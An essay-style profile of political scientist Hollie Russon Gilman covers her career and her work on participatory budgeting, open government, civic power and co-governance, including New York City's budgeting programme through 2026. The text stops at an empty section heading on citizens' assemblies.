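# Hollie Russon Gilman: her career and her work on public participation, from participatory budgeting to AI

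## Her career: Harvard, the White House and New America

Hollie Russon Gilman is an American political scientist who studies how residents can take part in government decisions. She wrote her doctoral dissertation at Harvard on participatory budgeting, a process in which residents vote on how to spend part of a public budget. She then advised the Obama White House on open government and became a fellow at New America, a think tank in Washington. Her books are *Democracy Reinvented* (2016) and, with the legal scholar K. Sabeel Rahman, *Civic Power* (2019). She has also written about how cities use artificial intelligence.

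An early interest in technology connects Gilman's work on city budgets to her work on AI. As a graduate student, she was already studying whether phones and websites could give citizens more power over officials. Around 2016, when her first book came out, she told an interviewer at Columbia University that public policy at times overvalues ease and efficiency. She contrasted making a decision about governance with withdrawing money from a cash machine. People want the machine to be quick, but they also want legitimacy, transparency and trust from a government, and a purely efficient process can work against those. She argued that digital tools should serve as "amplifiers" of participation. Her later articles raise the same concern about generative AI, the systems that produce text, images and other content.

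### The terms she works with

In participatory budgeting, residents propose projects, develop them and vote on which ones to fund. The leftist Workers' Party started it in Porto Alegre, Brazil, in 1989, and it reached the United States twenty years later, when a Chicago alderman let residents of his ward decide how to spend his discretionary funds. Russon Gilman (2016), in *Engaging Citizens*, breaks the process into four stages. Officials first tell residents what government programmes do and cost. Neighbourhood assemblies then set out what the area needs. Some residents volunteer as budget delegates and work with officials to turn the ideas into workable proposals, and finally a larger group of residents votes. The main difference from a town hall meeting is the vote, which officials are supposed to treat as binding.

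Open government is a wider term for policies that make government more transparent and let the public take part in and scrutinise its work. Civic technology means digital tools that help residents deal with, inform or influence government. One of her examples is Citizens Connect, a Boston app for reporting and tracking complaints about city services. The two ideas overlap, but residents can use an app like this to get a pothole filled without having a say in the road budget.

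In co-governance, officials and community members make or carry out public decisions together. Gilman and Schmitt (2023), in *Revitalizing Civic Engagement through Collaborative Governance*, count both New York City's participatory budgeting and Paris's permanent citizens' assembly as examples. A citizens' assembly is a group of residents, usually chosen by lottery, who study an issue, deliberate and make recommendations. American participatory budgeting takes whoever turns up, without a lottery, so its organisers have to worry about hearing only from people who already go to meetings.

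### Harvard

Russon Gilman graduated from the University of Chicago with highest honours in political science, then earned a master's and a doctorate in Harvard's Department of Government, according to New America's profile *Hollie Russon Gilman*. Her dissertation, *The Participatory Turn* (Russon Gilman, 2012), followed participatory budgeting from its first use in the United States, in Chicago, to its much larger version in New York.

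The best account of her student years is Harvard Kennedy School's profile *Hollie Russon Gilman*, which must date from about 2011 or early 2012, since it lists a spring 2012 journal article as forthcoming. She was then helping non-governmental organisations in developing countries use communication technology to hold their governments to account, as part of the Transparency and Accountability Initiative, which received money from the Open Society Foundations. She did field research in India and Eastern Europe, and wrote several documents arguing that technology was not enough without a strategic understanding of the politics around it. For the World Bank Institute, she led a team that monitored and evaluated participatory budgeting by mobile phone, with partners in Africa and Latin America. She also ran a research team for Participedia, an online collection of cases of participatory democracy.

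Another Harvard venture, the Gettysburg Project, brought Gilman closer to American politics. Archon Fung and Marshall Ganz, both on the Kennedy School faculty, launched it because they thought efforts to improve public engagement in the United States had failed. According to Zitha's *New Gettysburg Project Seeks to Bridge Research & Practice*, they wanted scholars and practitioners to work out together what kinds of engagement have real consequences. Georgetown's Beeck Center, in its profile *Hollie Russon Gilman*, credits her as a founding researcher and organiser of the project. This is credible because the student profile describes her as already working with Fung, Ganz and the project's co-organiser Anna Burger on a series of Harvard sessions about reviving citizen engagement.

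### The White House post

By 2013 Russon Gilman was Open Government and Innovation Policy Advisor in the White House, the title beside her name on *Open Government is an Open Conversation*, a White House blog post by Ellman and Gilman. Her biographies give no dates for the job. The post indicates that it was written about a year and a half after September 2011, and the Beeck Center lists her as an advisor to Harvard's government innovation awards in 2014–15, so she probably held the White House job for some time between her 2012 dissertation and that appointment.

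She worked in the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Mulligan (2024), speaking as an official there a decade later, said the office advised the president and senior staff on science and technology and coordinated federal technology policy. Such an office can bring people together and press other agencies to act, but other agencies, chiefly the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), held the federal money that cities might put to a public vote.

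The agenda she joined dated from President Obama's first day in office, when he committed his administration to transparency and, according to the White House (2014), told it to find new ways of using the knowledge of ordinary Americans. In 2011 the United States and seven other countries, among them Brazil, Indonesia and the United Kingdom, launched the Open Government Partnership. Each member country works with civil-society groups to draw up a National Action Plan, a published list of pledges on transparency, accountability and participation. Independent researchers then review what the government did. The first American plan came out in 2011 with 26 initiatives. In March 2013 the White House (2013) promised to continue the work in the president's second term and to write a second plan that year.

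In their post, Russon Gilman and Lisa Ellman, the White House's chief counsellor for the Open Government Partnership, asked for help writing the new plan. They reported that the administration had fulfilled 24 of the first plan's 26 commitments, and that more than 9.6 million people had used We the People, its petition website, though that figure doesn't show whether any petition changed a policy. For the new plan, they said the White House would gather ideas through Quora, Google+ and Twitter, meet open government groups, ask federal agencies what they had learned and look abroad for examples. The meetings, at least, took place. The U.S. government's *Final Self-Assessment Report for the Open Government Partnership* (2016) describes one general meeting with civil-society groups and five on particular subjects, including public participation.

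The second plan came out in December 2013 with 23 commitments, according to the White House's *The United States Commitment to the Open Government Partnership and Open Government* (2016). After additions in September 2014, the government reported on 26. Many concerned access to information. Agencies were to improve how they handled Freedom of Information Act requests, manage their email records better, review old nuclear secrets for release, and publish more data. A few involved public participation through the petition site, easier commenting on draft regulations, and participatory budgeting.

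Participatory budgeting was awkward to include in a federal plan because the budgets belonged to cities and their council members. In the full text, which survives on the Open Government Partnership's page *Promote Public Participation in Community Spending Decisions (US0043)*, the administration promised to work in 2014 with the National League of Cities, non-profits, philanthropies and interested cities to create tools and best practices, make more communities aware of the method and teach them its benefits. It also noted that cities could use the process to allocate some of their housing and community development money from HUD. The commitment set no target for the number of cities and offered no new money.

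Opinions of the pledge differed from the start. In commentaries he and Cioffi wrote on the plan, Matt Leighninger of the Deliberative Democracy Consortium called it the plan's most promising element for building democracy. The partnership's reviewers rated its ambition as low. Both judgements are reasonable, because Leighninger was assessing the method, which lets residents make an actual decision, while the reviewers were rating the federal government's commitment, which was mostly to publicize it.

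It is plausible that Russon Gilman put participatory budgeting into the second open government action plan, but nobody has documented it. An early Opensource.com profile, *Hollie Russon Gilman*, says she worked on the second-term agenda "including participatory budgeting as part of U.S. Open Government commitments". The Beeck Center adds that she worked to implement commitments that ran across several agencies. The timing also suggests she was involved. She joined the office soon after writing a dissertation on participatory budgeting, and the next plan included a pledge to promote it, with that office in the lead. But such biographies usually come from their subjects, and other officials signed the public documents. Nick Sinai and Gayle Smith announced the plan, as FedScoop reported in *Transparency in focus in second open government action plan*. Lynn Overmann and Vivian Graubard wrote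 the White House account of the meeting that followed, which doesn't mention her. She did invite the public, under her own name, to take part in drafting the plan.

### What came of the pledge

The administration's main step was a day-long meeting at the White House in 2014. Agnes Rivera, who lived in New York public housing, spoke about working on the budget process with her neighbours. Ashish Goel of Stanford and Betsy Vandercook, an alderman's chief of staff, showed an online voting tool they had tried in Chicago the week before. HUD then put up a web page telling grantees they could use participatory budgeting to consult residents about federal funds. In its self-assessment, the government marked the commitment complete and reported that "some interested communities" were exploring the idea with federal money, but did not name any.

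In *Engaging Citizens*, published after she left the White House, Russon Gilman wrote that cities such as Buffalo, New York, were already exploring the use of federal block grants for participatory budgeting. Her endnote leads to an online petition asking Buffalo's mayor to introduce the process. The petition is evidence that some residents wanted it, but much weaker evidence that the city was considering it.

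A third plan, in October 2015, renewed the pledge but reduced it to a White House workshop that would collect promises from those who came. The workshop took place on 22 and 23 February 2016, with Harvard's Ash Center for Democratic Governance and Innovation as co-host. Russon Gilman was a fellow at the Ash Center by then, though the report from one participating organisation, the Great Cities Institute's *GCI Attends 2nd White House Convening on Participatory Budgeting*, does not mention her. According to the institute, local officials and activists new to the method promised to build political support at home, and federal agencies that already backed it promised to win over others. The institute's delegate, Thea Crum, told the meeting that participatory budgeting needed larger budgets that could fund programmes as well as construction if it was to meet the most pressing needs of poor communities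 of colour.

The Open Government Partnership's reviewers later assessed the results in *Participatory Budgets and Responsive Spending (US0086)*. They credited the government with holding the workshop, which 75 people attended, but called the gain for civic participation marginal. They found no evidence that the workshop had led to participatory budgeting in any publicly funded project, and no follow-up by the government.

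Participatory budgeting spread in these years, but local politicians and non-profits were behind the growth, which was under way well before the first federal pledge. Josh Lerner, who ran the non-profit Participatory Budgeting Project, told the 2014 meeting that more than 40 American cities, districts, schools and other institutions were using it. In a remark that Gilman quotes, he estimated that participants and dollars had roughly doubled every year since 2011. White House attention may have helped local supporters make their case to sceptical colleagues, but nobody seems to have measured whether it did.

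### New America, Columbia and Georgetown

After the White House, Russon Gilman became a civic innovation fellow at what was then the New America Foundation. By early 2016 she was also a postdoctoral scholar at Columbia University's School of International and Public Affairs, where she and Ari Wallach taught a course on technology and the future of governance. In a talk about her first book, she suggested a central federal office devoted to engaging more citizens in governance, according to the GovLab's summary of the talk, *Participatory Budgeting and Civic Innovation in the Digital Age*. The participatory budgeting pledge had lacked a body responsible for following up, and this office would have provided one.

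In July 2019, Russon Gilman signed an article for the news site Axios, *Innovative budgeting gives communities a say in spending* (Russon Gilman, 2019), as a fellow of both New America's Political Reform Program and Georgetown's Beeck Center. The Beeck Center now lists her among its past fellows.

Her biographies give different titles for her New America fellowship. New America's own page has "Fellow" in the heading and "Senior Fellow" in the text. Next City's author page *Stories by Hollie Russon Gilman* has "Senior Fellow", and Sunnylands' profile *Hollie Russon Gilman* has "political reform fellow". None of the pages is dated, so it is unclear whether she was promoted or the pages use the title loosely. All three also describe her as an affiliate of the Ash Center, but Harvard's own listing has her as an Affiliate Democracy Fellow from 2016 to 2023. The New America and Next City pages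 still describe *Civic Power*, from 2019, as her most recent book-length work, so they may well be out of date on Harvard too, and they are poor evidence of the posts she holds in late 2026. New America published her work with Mark Schmitt on co-governance in October 2023, and she has been affiliated with its Political Reform Program for most of her career since the White House.

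## Democracy Reinvented: participatory budgeting in New York City

Gilman's dissertation and the book that followed it, *Democracy Reinvented* (2016), draw mainly on the first year of participatory budgeting in New York City, from the autumn of 2011 to the vote in March 2012. The dissertation also examines the earlier project in Chicago, and the book adds a youth programme in Boston. In both, she asks whether a method from Brazil can work in American cities, and whether residents gain anything from it beyond the projects it funds.

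### From Porto Alegre to Flatbush

When the Workers' Party began participatory budgeting in Porto Alegre in 1989, Brazil had recently emerged from twenty-one years of military dictatorship. The party wanted to deter corruption, give citizens a direct say in decisions and improve services, above all for the poor. Gilman notes in *Engaging Citizens* that researchers later linked the method to higher spending on sanitation and health and to lower infant mortality. The American version, which Chicago alderman Joe Moore introduced in 2009 with $1.3 million, was more modest.

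New York's City Council had its own reasons to try participatory budgeting. According to Participedia, the Council's speaker could set a member's discretionary budget between $3 million and $11 million, and the Council had had a series of corruption scandals. Four of its 51 members signed up for the pilot: Melissa Mark-Viverito in Manhattan and the Bronx, Eric Ulrich in Queens, and Brad Lander and Jumaane Williams in Brooklyn. Two non-profits, the Participatory Budgeting Project and Community Voices Heard, led the citywide steering committee. They had about $200,000 less than they expected, so most of the people running the process worked unpaid.

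In October 2011, residents of Williams's District 45, in Flatbush, gathered in neighbourhood assemblies and discussed in small groups what the area needed. They produced 278 rough ideas, according to The Nation's *Participatory Budgeting Hits New York City*. From November to early March, volunteer budget delegates met at least every other week to merge overlapping ideas, find out what things cost and check with city agencies what was possible. Hazel Martinez, a delegate on the public safety committee, recalled a Saturday-night meeting and trips all over Flatbush to assess the lighting in parks. Another resident, Gracie Xavier, was less involved than she thought she should have been, because the meetings clashed with her job.

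The delegates took their drafts to a second round of assemblies in February, and thirteen proposals reached the ballot. At the end of March 1,100 people voted, each for up to five projects. Voting was open to adults living in the district, including non-citizens. Voters chose security cameras, floodlights for the parks, computers for an after-school programme and money towards a space for a community resource centre, at a total cost of $1.05 million.

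After the vote, Williams still had to take the winning projects to the Council for approval that summer, the speaker decided the final allocations, and no law obliged members to keep their promise. The city was then responsible for building the projects, and Participedia recorded doubts about whether residents could monitor the work. Porto Alegre's experience was a reason for concern. A new administration took over there in 2005 and invested in projects outside the participatory process, and by 2012 more than a thousand projects that residents had chosen were still outstanding.

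Participedia's preliminary figures for the four districts total about 6,070 voters and $5.3 million. A council district has roughly 160,000 residents, so about one in a hundred residents voted. The city's capital budget for the year was $9.2 billion.

### Who took part and what they gained

In *Transformative Deliberations* (2012), an article drawn from the dissertation, Russon Gilman explains that she followed budget committees in all four districts and conducted surveys and in-depth interviews. She identified the districts only as A to D to protect the participants. For the book, she also did fieldwork in Boston in 2014, where people aged twelve to twenty-five voted on $1 million of city spending. The book opens with a Boston teenager who said he "was forced to go" to his first meeting and then volunteered for several months.

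He is an example of what Gilman calls "new citizens", people with no earlier involvement in public life. On one seven-member committee in New York, she counted two "usual suspects" and at least two people who had never taken part in politics. The members included a high school student and a man living in a homeless shelter.

Surveys by the Urban Justice Center, a New York non-profit, partly support her. In the 2014–15 cycle, 57% of participatory budgeting voters identified as people of colour, more than the 47% of voters in local elections but less than the 66% of the city's population. Celina Su, a political scientist who sat on the steering committee and the research board, reviewed *Democracy Reinvented* in *Re-Engaging the Disenfranchised* (2016). She adds that nearly 30% of those surveyed had household incomes of $25,000 or less, and that a quarter reported a barrier to voting in regular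 elections, most likely their age, immigration status or a criminal record. She attributes this participation to door-knocking, materials in eight languages and assemblies for particular groups. Turnout varied a lot between districts and seemed to depend partly on how much of this outreach each one did.

Gilman separates the material results, meaning the projects, from what she calls "existential" ones. Participants learned how local government works, got to know officials and neighbours, and felt more a part of their community. She thinks these gains matter more than the projects. A woman in Harlem told her, "I finally got to see how the sausage is made." Such testimony is believable, but it comes from people who chose to take part and had the time. Gilman's dissertation lists the high cost of engagement and "process exhaustion" among the serious problems with the method.

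Her evidence on the projects is thinner. By her own criteria, 38% of the pilot's projects were innovative, compared with 15% in matched districts that did not use the process. If she was counting winning projects, as Su's review says, 38% is ten of the 26 that Participedia lists. Su wanted to know how she had reached the figures and what the data looked like. The comparison is suggestive at most, because there were so few projects and "innovative" is such a loose category. She also concedes in her book that none of the innovative projects departed radically from what the city had built before.

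### Deliberation against results

The delegates were supposed to give everyone a hearing, but they also had to write proposals that city agencies would accept, and the two jobs conflicted. Porto Alegre had separate assemblies for broad themes and for public works, while New York's delegates had to do everything in one set of meetings. How they managed depended a good deal on the facilitator who ran their committee.

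In District A the facilitator, a professional, led a mostly white and well-educated committee. He had delegates circulate their proposals by email before the final meeting, came with notes on every project and left no time for discussion. Most delegates were glad the meeting was short. But one lamented that a project was "dead" after five months of work. Another asked, "Was this process really up to the people?" City agencies had rejected her plan, which had artistic and cultural elements and needed approval from several of them.

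District C's facilitator missed as many meetings as she ran. One session, meant to produce firm proposals, started 45 minutes late and ended without clear next steps, though everybody had been heard. Later, council members and organisers warned the group that its most creative project would probably never be realistic. The four delegates present put it on the ballot anyway, and it got few votes. A results-minded facilitator elsewhere had vetoed a similar project. The District C delegates did not regret theirs, and one of them said, "This is just the beginning."

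Russon Gilman recommends that facilitators compromise by steering towards workable proposals while leaving room for argument and some unlikely ideas. She found that firm direction could help people talk. In District B, where one delegate had left a meeting in tears, it kept a diverse group away from personal quarrels long enough for members to get to know one another. The advice is sensible, but the districts also differed in wealth, education, staffing and how well residents already knew each other. Four cases are too few to separate the effect of the facilitator's style from these differences, and she admits that another model might have done better.

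### Digital tools

Technology played only a small part in the pilot. Residents submitted 180 ideas online in Lander's district, 17 in Flatbush and 8 in Ulrich's part of Queens. In the book, Gilman describes a rapid exchange of fourteen emails between delegates who disagreed about how to choose projects. The exchange spared them a tense argument in person, but it risked silencing anyone who could not write quickly and confidently in English. She concluded that digital tools "simply cannot replace face-to-face interactions".

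Gilman was still hopeful, and in a 2016 article for Brookings she suggested that New York's digital ballots could be an example to other cities. Su was more doubtful, citing a usability study by Whitney Quesenbery and Taapsi Ramchandani, who found that people liked the idea of digital ballots but that paper ones worked better in real polling places. Other researchers in the city had found that people who learned of the process online were more likely to be white and well off, while those who heard by word of mouth were more likely to be poor. Su advised putting low-tech methods first and choosing text messages over anything that needs a smartphone or wifi.

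Josh Lerner of the Participatory Budgeting Project raised a different problem when he reviewed the book for Stanford Social Innovation Review. He wrote that Gilman expects technology to make the process easier to expand but acknowledges that moving it online takes away the human contact that keeps people involved.

### Why the limit to capital projects matters

The four council members offered capital funds, which pay for physical improvements, and the main programme still uses them. Under current City Council rules, a project must cost at least $50,000 and last at least five years. After-school programmes and extra bus services do not qualify. Flatbush could therefore put capital funds towards a space where residents would get help finding jobs, but not towards paying the people who would help them.

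The limit also affects what residents ask for. One participant told Su's research board that it had taught him to "think small", so he dropped affordable housing and concentrated on projects he knew would get through. Some agency staff saw the money as a way to finish work that budget shortfalls had interrupted. In Seattle, where young people could pay for services, they spent almost half of a $700,000 budget on help for the homeless. New Yorkers could not fund such services, though they might not have chosen to anyway.

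### Can participation answer distrust?

Gilman presents participatory budgeting as a remedy for what she calls the "democratic trust deficit". She cites a 2014 Gallup survey in which 17% of American adults had a great deal of confidence in the president and 10% had a great deal in Congress. She puts more of the blame on institutions than do the many political scientists who believe that most citizens do not want to be involved in politics and are badly equipped for it. People vote every two years, have few ways to express their preferences between elections, and deal with a government that is slow to respond. Participatory budgeting lets them make an actual decision. Officials learn more about what residents want, residents learn what officials can and cannot do, and each side has more reason to trust the other.

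This works only if people leave with more trust than they had when they arrived, and her 2012 article doesn't measure trust before and after. Some of what she reports suggests the opposite. The District A delegate with the arts project was already sceptical of politicians, and the process gave her another reason to be. The problem and the remedy also involve different levels of government, since the Gallup figures are about Washington and the remedy is a council member's discretionary fund.

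Su and Lerner both asked for more data, though they had helped to run the New York process and wanted it to succeed. Lerner accepts that civic rewards keep people involved, but he thinks the promise of power first brings them in. He says the most effective slogan was "Real money, real power", and that poor residents and immigrants came because organisers recruited them.

Su's main objection is about power. Gilman treats participatory budgeting as part of a good-government agenda of transparency, participation and accountability. Su sees plenty of evidence for the first two, but she is not convinced that residents can use the process to hold officials to account, as Brazilians did. City agencies helped decide which proposals were feasible, and well-organised parents' groups might benefit most. Su also found little in the book about equity, which was one of the programme's stated goals. Gilman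 does not mention Occupy Wall Street, which often came up at the assemblies Su attended. On power, Su has the stronger argument, and it is supported by events in District A, where delegates learned a great deal about the agencies' rules but had no means of changing them.

The reviewer in *Political Science Quarterly*, quoted by New America (2017), compared the book with other works on city budgets and called it "a refreshing alternative" because Gilman asks residents for their priorities instead of assuming that officials already reflect them. That is a good reason to read the book, but it does not show whether participatory budgeting restores trust.

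### What later research found

*Testing the Participation Hypothesis* (Carlson, Reynolds and Johnson, 2021) provided a firmer test of whether New York's participants became more likely to vote in regular elections. The study linked participants to their state voter records and compared them with similar voters in council districts that had no participatory budgeting. It used coarsened exact matching, which sorts people into broad bands by their known traits and compares only those in the same bands. Taking part raised the probability of voting by 8.4 percentage points on average. The effect was larger for young, Black, poorer and less educated voters, and for people who belonged to a racial minority in their neighbourhood.

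The study by Carlson and colleagues is the best evidence for Gilman's claim that participatory budgeting changes people as citizens, and the pattern it found fits her account of new citizens. The true effect may be smaller than the study's estimate, because matching can only account for traits that researchers can observe, and someone who turns up to vote on park lighting may already be growing more interested in politics. The study also measured turnout, which doesn't show whether people trust the government, since some vote because they distrust it.

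*Who is interested in participating in participatory budgeting*, which draws on a survey, reports more interest among younger, Black and Latino respondents. But interest was also higher among people of higher socioeconomic status and those who thought their neighbourhood was in good condition. This fits Su's point that poorer residents come when someone makes an effort to invite them.

There is some evidence that small participatory budgeting projects can lead to larger spending by the city. In the pilot, the most popular project in Lander's district was the repair of two school bathrooms for $150,000. In *Towards a "PB+"*, Su (2026) writes that the process made so many New Yorkers indignant about school bathrooms that the education department doubled its budget for them in 2014–15, from $70 million to $140 million. The increase was more than twice the $31.9 million that residents allocated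 directly in that cycle. Her paper is a policy memo, however, and does not rule out other causes.

### The programme in 2025 and 2026

Participatory budgeting has lasted in New York, but it has stopped growing in most respects. When it resumed after the pandemic, 29 council members took part and more than 60,000 residents helped allocate nearly $32 million, according to the New York City Council (2023). Two years later, the New York City Council (2025) reported more than 93,000 voters, but only 24 districts and $30 million, slightly less money than in 2014–15 even before adjusting for inflation. The number of districts then fell to 22, according to results the New York City Council (2026) published in May.

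Council members still choose whether to join. The current cycle again has 22 districts, with a vote due in April 2027. Only two of the four pilot districts are taking part, Flatbush's District 45 and Lander's old district. In Upper Manhattan, residents have sent in over 100 ideas for spending $1 million, including mental health facilities for homeless people, as Chaudhary (2026) reported in *West Harlem residents propose street beautification, park upgrades as participatory budgeting ideas*. The rule that the money must go to capital projects has occasional exceptions. District 2's winners in 2026 included a mentoring programme and a food safety course, at $15,000 each.

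A separate citywide programme, The People's Money, covers much of what the Council's version leaves out. Created after voters approved a city charter change in 2018, it pays for services from the mayor's budget, though again the sums are small. Anyone aged 11 or over can vote, according to WNYC's *The vote is in for The People's Money*. The Riverdale Press' *Riverdale residents help shape proposals for $4 million in NYC participatory budgeting* describes Bronx residents in November 2026 proposing maternal mental health services and help for immigrant women starting businesses.

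Su, who has been involved since 2011, now says that participatory budgeting in New York has "a mixed reputation at best". She blames limited money and weak support from the previous mayor, Eric Adams, and complains that neither programme is adequately evaluated. She wants Mayor Zohran Mamdani's administration to connect the small projects to fights over the main budget. Her model is a ballot item in Lander's old district that offered $250,000 towards the $15 million cost of making a subway station accessible. The stated purpose on the ballot was to put pressure on the transit authority to find the rest, and Su says it worked.

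## Civic Power and the co-governance work that followed

Celina Su's main objection to *Democracy Reinvented* was about power, which became the subject of Gilman's next book, *Civic Power* (Rahman and Gilman, 2019). Rahman and Gilman argue that American democracy is in crisis because some groups have far more influence over government than others, and that most reformers do not address this imbalance. They use "civic power" to mean the lasting ability of ordinary people, especially excluded groups, to shape public decisions. The two had worked together in the Gettysburg Project since 2013. When the book came out, Rahman was president of Demos, a think tank that campaigns for racial and economic equality.

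### Why transparency and civility fall short

Many scholars were then warning that President Trump was breaking the unwritten rules of politics, such as accepting one's opponents as legitimate. Rahman and Gilman agree that he was dangerous, but see him as a symptom as well as a cause. They argue that restoring only the manners of earlier presidencies would bring back a system that had already failed many people.

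Rahman and Gilman give two reasons for this failure. The first is economic inequality. Business groups built up their lobbying from the 1970s, while unions and other organisations with large memberships shrank. Professional advocacy groups took over some of the work, but they have few members. Businesses then use their influence to weaken their rivals, for example by backing "right to work" laws, which stop unions from requiring all the workers they represent to pay fees. The second reason is exclusion by race and gender. People in a heavily policed neighbourhood may have had the vote for decades and still have little say over the officials who affect them most.

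The claim about inequality draws on a large body of research, including work by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page on whose preferences become policy. Political scientists still disagree about the size of the gap in influence between rich and middle-income Americans, partly because the two groups want the same thing on most issues.

In an extract for an organisers' magazine, Gilman and Rahman describe four conventional theories of reform. One is that incivility is the problem and dialogue the remedy. Another is that transparency will make officials behave better because the public can watch them. A third is that experts with good data should make more of the decisions, and a fourth is that special interests have hijacked the system and should be driven out. Gilman and Rahman find some truth in all four, but think they rest on the mistaken assumption that people basically agree about policy and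 that politics only gets in the way. In their view, some groups benefit from the present arrangements and will fight to keep them.

Transparency measures take time and money to use. Anyone can comment on a draft regulation or file a Freedom of Information Act request, but companies can pay people to do it, and Rahman and Gilman conclude that information requests tend to favour business. This criticism also applies to Gilman's earlier work promoting open government at the White House, since many of the administration's pledges were promises to publish more information.

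### Organising, and something to organise around

Rahman and Gilman want two changes that depend on each other. The first is more investment in organisations that have members, work all year round and find leaders in their own communities. They cite the 2008 Obama campaign as a cautionary example, because its volunteers ended up as a mailing list for fundraising. The second is to build what they call "hooks and levers" into government, especially the agencies and local boards that make most day-to-day decisions. These are formal points at which an organised group can affect a decision, such as a seat on a board or a vote on how to spend money. A seat gives people a reason to organise, and a strong organisation makes it harder for officials to ignore whoever holds the seat.

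Rahman and Gilman also want agencies to have enough power to meet people's demands, and communities to have ways of holding those agencies to account. Each is of little use without the other, because residents can spend months advising a committee that has no money or legal powers, and a strong agency that residents can't hold to account can ignore them and listen to the industry it regulates. Rahman and Gilman therefore disagree both with conservatives who want to shrink the bureaucracy and with liberals who want to insulate it from politics.

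The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau is their main federal example. Congress created it in 2010, after the financial crisis, to regulate mortgages, credit cards and other consumer loans. Borrowers and the groups that represent them gained an agency with real powers over lenders, online channels for complaints, and some influence over what the bureau worked on. But this openness depended on who was in charge. Under President Trump, acting director Mick Mulvaney cut the budget, took enforcement powers away from the fair lending office and dismissed the bureau's outside advisory board. By late 2019 Gilman and Rahman were calling the bureau "now-neutered". In 2025 the second Trump administration tried to lay off most of its staff.

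State wage boards gave low-paid workers a more direct kind of power. In New York, the labour commissioner can appoint a board of representatives of workers, employers and the public to recommend a minimum wage for one industry. Fast-food workers campaigning for $15 an hour testified before such a board in 2015. It recommended $15 for the big chains, phased in over several years, and the commissioner agreed. The workers had won a raise without getting a bill through the legislature. However, the commissioner chooses whether to call a board and can reject its advice, so workers also need a sympathetic governor.

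Rahman and Gilman use bank lending as an example of how transparency can be useful. The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act of 1975 made banks reveal where they lent. The Community Reinvestment Act of 1977 required regulators to consider how well a bank served its whole area, including poor neighbourhoods, before letting it merge or open branches. Community groups could study the figures, object to a merger and drop the objection if the bank promised to lend more locally. But regulators rarely blocked a merger, and the 1977 act did not cover independent mortgage companies, which came to make many of the loans.

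Rahman and Gilman call this kind of monitoring by residents "organized distrust". Gilman had hoped in *Democracy Reinvented* that participation would restore trust, but here residents do better by staying suspicious, provided they have the figures and a way to make the bank respond.

### A cooler view of civic technology

In 2016, Gilman was hopeful about digital tools but insisted that they could not replace meetings. In 2019, she and Rahman advised funders to look beyond "the glamour of easy-fix tech solutions". They wrote that open data and better websites may be useful but don't shift power by themselves, and that new technology can make a policy less visible to the people it affects. They also wrote that year that collecting masses of online signatures would not be enough, whereas Gilman's 2013 White House post had presented the millions of people using the We the People petition site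 as an achievement.

Rahman and Gilman do think technology can help people who are already organising. One of their examples is Coworker.org, a website for workplace campaigns, where Starbucks baristas organised against unpredictable schedules. They value it because it helped people with the same employer form relationships and produce leaders.

Su had complained that Gilman's first book treated participatory budgeting as part of a good-government agenda. In *Civic Power*, Gilman and Rahman contrast it with that agenda and present it as a way to give residents lasting power. They also discuss the Occupy movement, which Su had noticed was missing from the first book.

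### Reception and objections

Published responses to the book are favourable and mostly short. Archon Fung and Anne-Marie Slaughter endorsed it, but Fung had helped to found the Gettysburg Project and Slaughter ran New America. Micah Sifry recommended it in *The American Prospect* but warned that recovery would take time. In the library journal *Choice*, D. C. Downey praised its many examples of cities and organisations that had built connections between different groups. Detailed scholarly criticism seems scarce, and the authors do not appear to have replied to any in print.

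The cases themselves suggest the objection that whoever controls an institution can remove the hooks. Rahman and Gilman discuss an earlier example, the War on Poverty of the 1960s, which required "maximum feasible participation" by the poor in local programmes and provoked a backlash from local officials and businesses. They answer that participation should be visible enough for people to notice its loss, and that organisations outside government should be ready to defend it. That is reasonable, but the consumer bureau lost much of its power even though it was well known and had organised allies.

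It is also unclear who speaks for a community. Homeowners who oppose new housing are often better organised than the tenants who would live in it, and they can use a seat on a planning board just as well. The authors want institutions to favour groups with fewer resources, but somebody has to decide which groups qualify. Their cases show that such arrangements can work, but because the authors chose them as illustrations, they provide little evidence of how often similar efforts fail.

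### A trust for civic infrastructure

*Civic Power* advises philanthropies to give organisations money without conditions, stop making them compete for it, and pool funds with other donors. Gilman has since become connected with a project that pools donors' funds to pay for civic infrastructure, which means the places, organisations and programmes through which people meet and act together on public matters.

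The Trust for Civic Life grew out of a bipartisan commission's proposal for a national trust in *Our Common Purpose*, published by the American Academy of Arts & Sciences in 2020. The academy convened a working group the following year to develop the plan (Brown and Jodice, 2026, *Trust for Civic Life*). Seven large philanthropies had promised $24 million before the launch, according to the academy's newsletter. The trust started in 2024 and aims to put $50 million into 500 rural communities by 2028, an average of $100,000 each.

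Gilman's part in this is unclear. A July 2026 participant list from Columbia World Projects (2026) gives her affiliation as "New America/Trust for Civic Life" but not her role. She also belongs to a separate academy working group on local democracy, according to New America's *Political Reform Year in Review* (2025).

The trust has a gentler aim than *Civic Power*. The academy wants to connect people who would not otherwise meet, so that they develop a sense of common purpose. This is close to the faith in dialogue that Rahman and Gilman had criticised. Neighbours who get to know each other at a community centre may later organise, but the centre gives them no say in the town's decisions.

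In *Rebuilding the Art of Association*, Stid (2026) thinks the trust should care less about how many communities and participants it reaches and more about whether what it pays for will last. His model is Andrew Carnegie's libraries, which residents could use as they saw fit and still use a century later. Gilman has also written about buildings. In 2025 she and Ryan Eller argued in the *Chronicle of Philanthropy* that churches facing closure could become places for civic life.

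### The co-governance collection

Gilman and Schmitt's collection on co-governance, dated December 2022 on its cover, contains nine sets of interviews. The interviewees include a city manager in California, campaigners for paid family leave in Delaware and the head of New York City's Public Engagement Unit, which *Civic Power* had also covered. An earlier set of case studies came out in 2021.

In one of the more concrete interviews, Richard Young describes the work of CivicLex, a non-profit in Lexington, Kentucky. Residents there usually got to speak only at the final council meeting, when members were about to approve a decision, so CivicLex asked a thousand people how they dealt with city government. It then worked with residents and officials on proposals for hearing the public earlier. The boards for such projects are about half residents and half city staff. Residents thus helped write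 the proposals, but the council was still considering them at the time of the interview and could reject them.

CivicLex takes no position on the issues before the council. Young says this neutrality has won it support across the political spectrum, but it fits awkwardly with *Civic Power*, which treats politics as a contest between organised interests. Young shares the authors' doubts about transparency, which he calls pointless without relationships and some ability to act. He doubts that his methods would work in a much larger city.

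Gilman and Schmitt acknowledge that successful co-governance has so far been mostly local and hard to scale up. The collection's subtitle includes the phrase "stories of success", and the stories are told by people who run the programmes. They are a useful source of ideas for other cities, but judging whether co-governance changes decisions or restores trust would also require independent evaluations and accounts of programmes that failed.

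### The turn to citizens' assemblies

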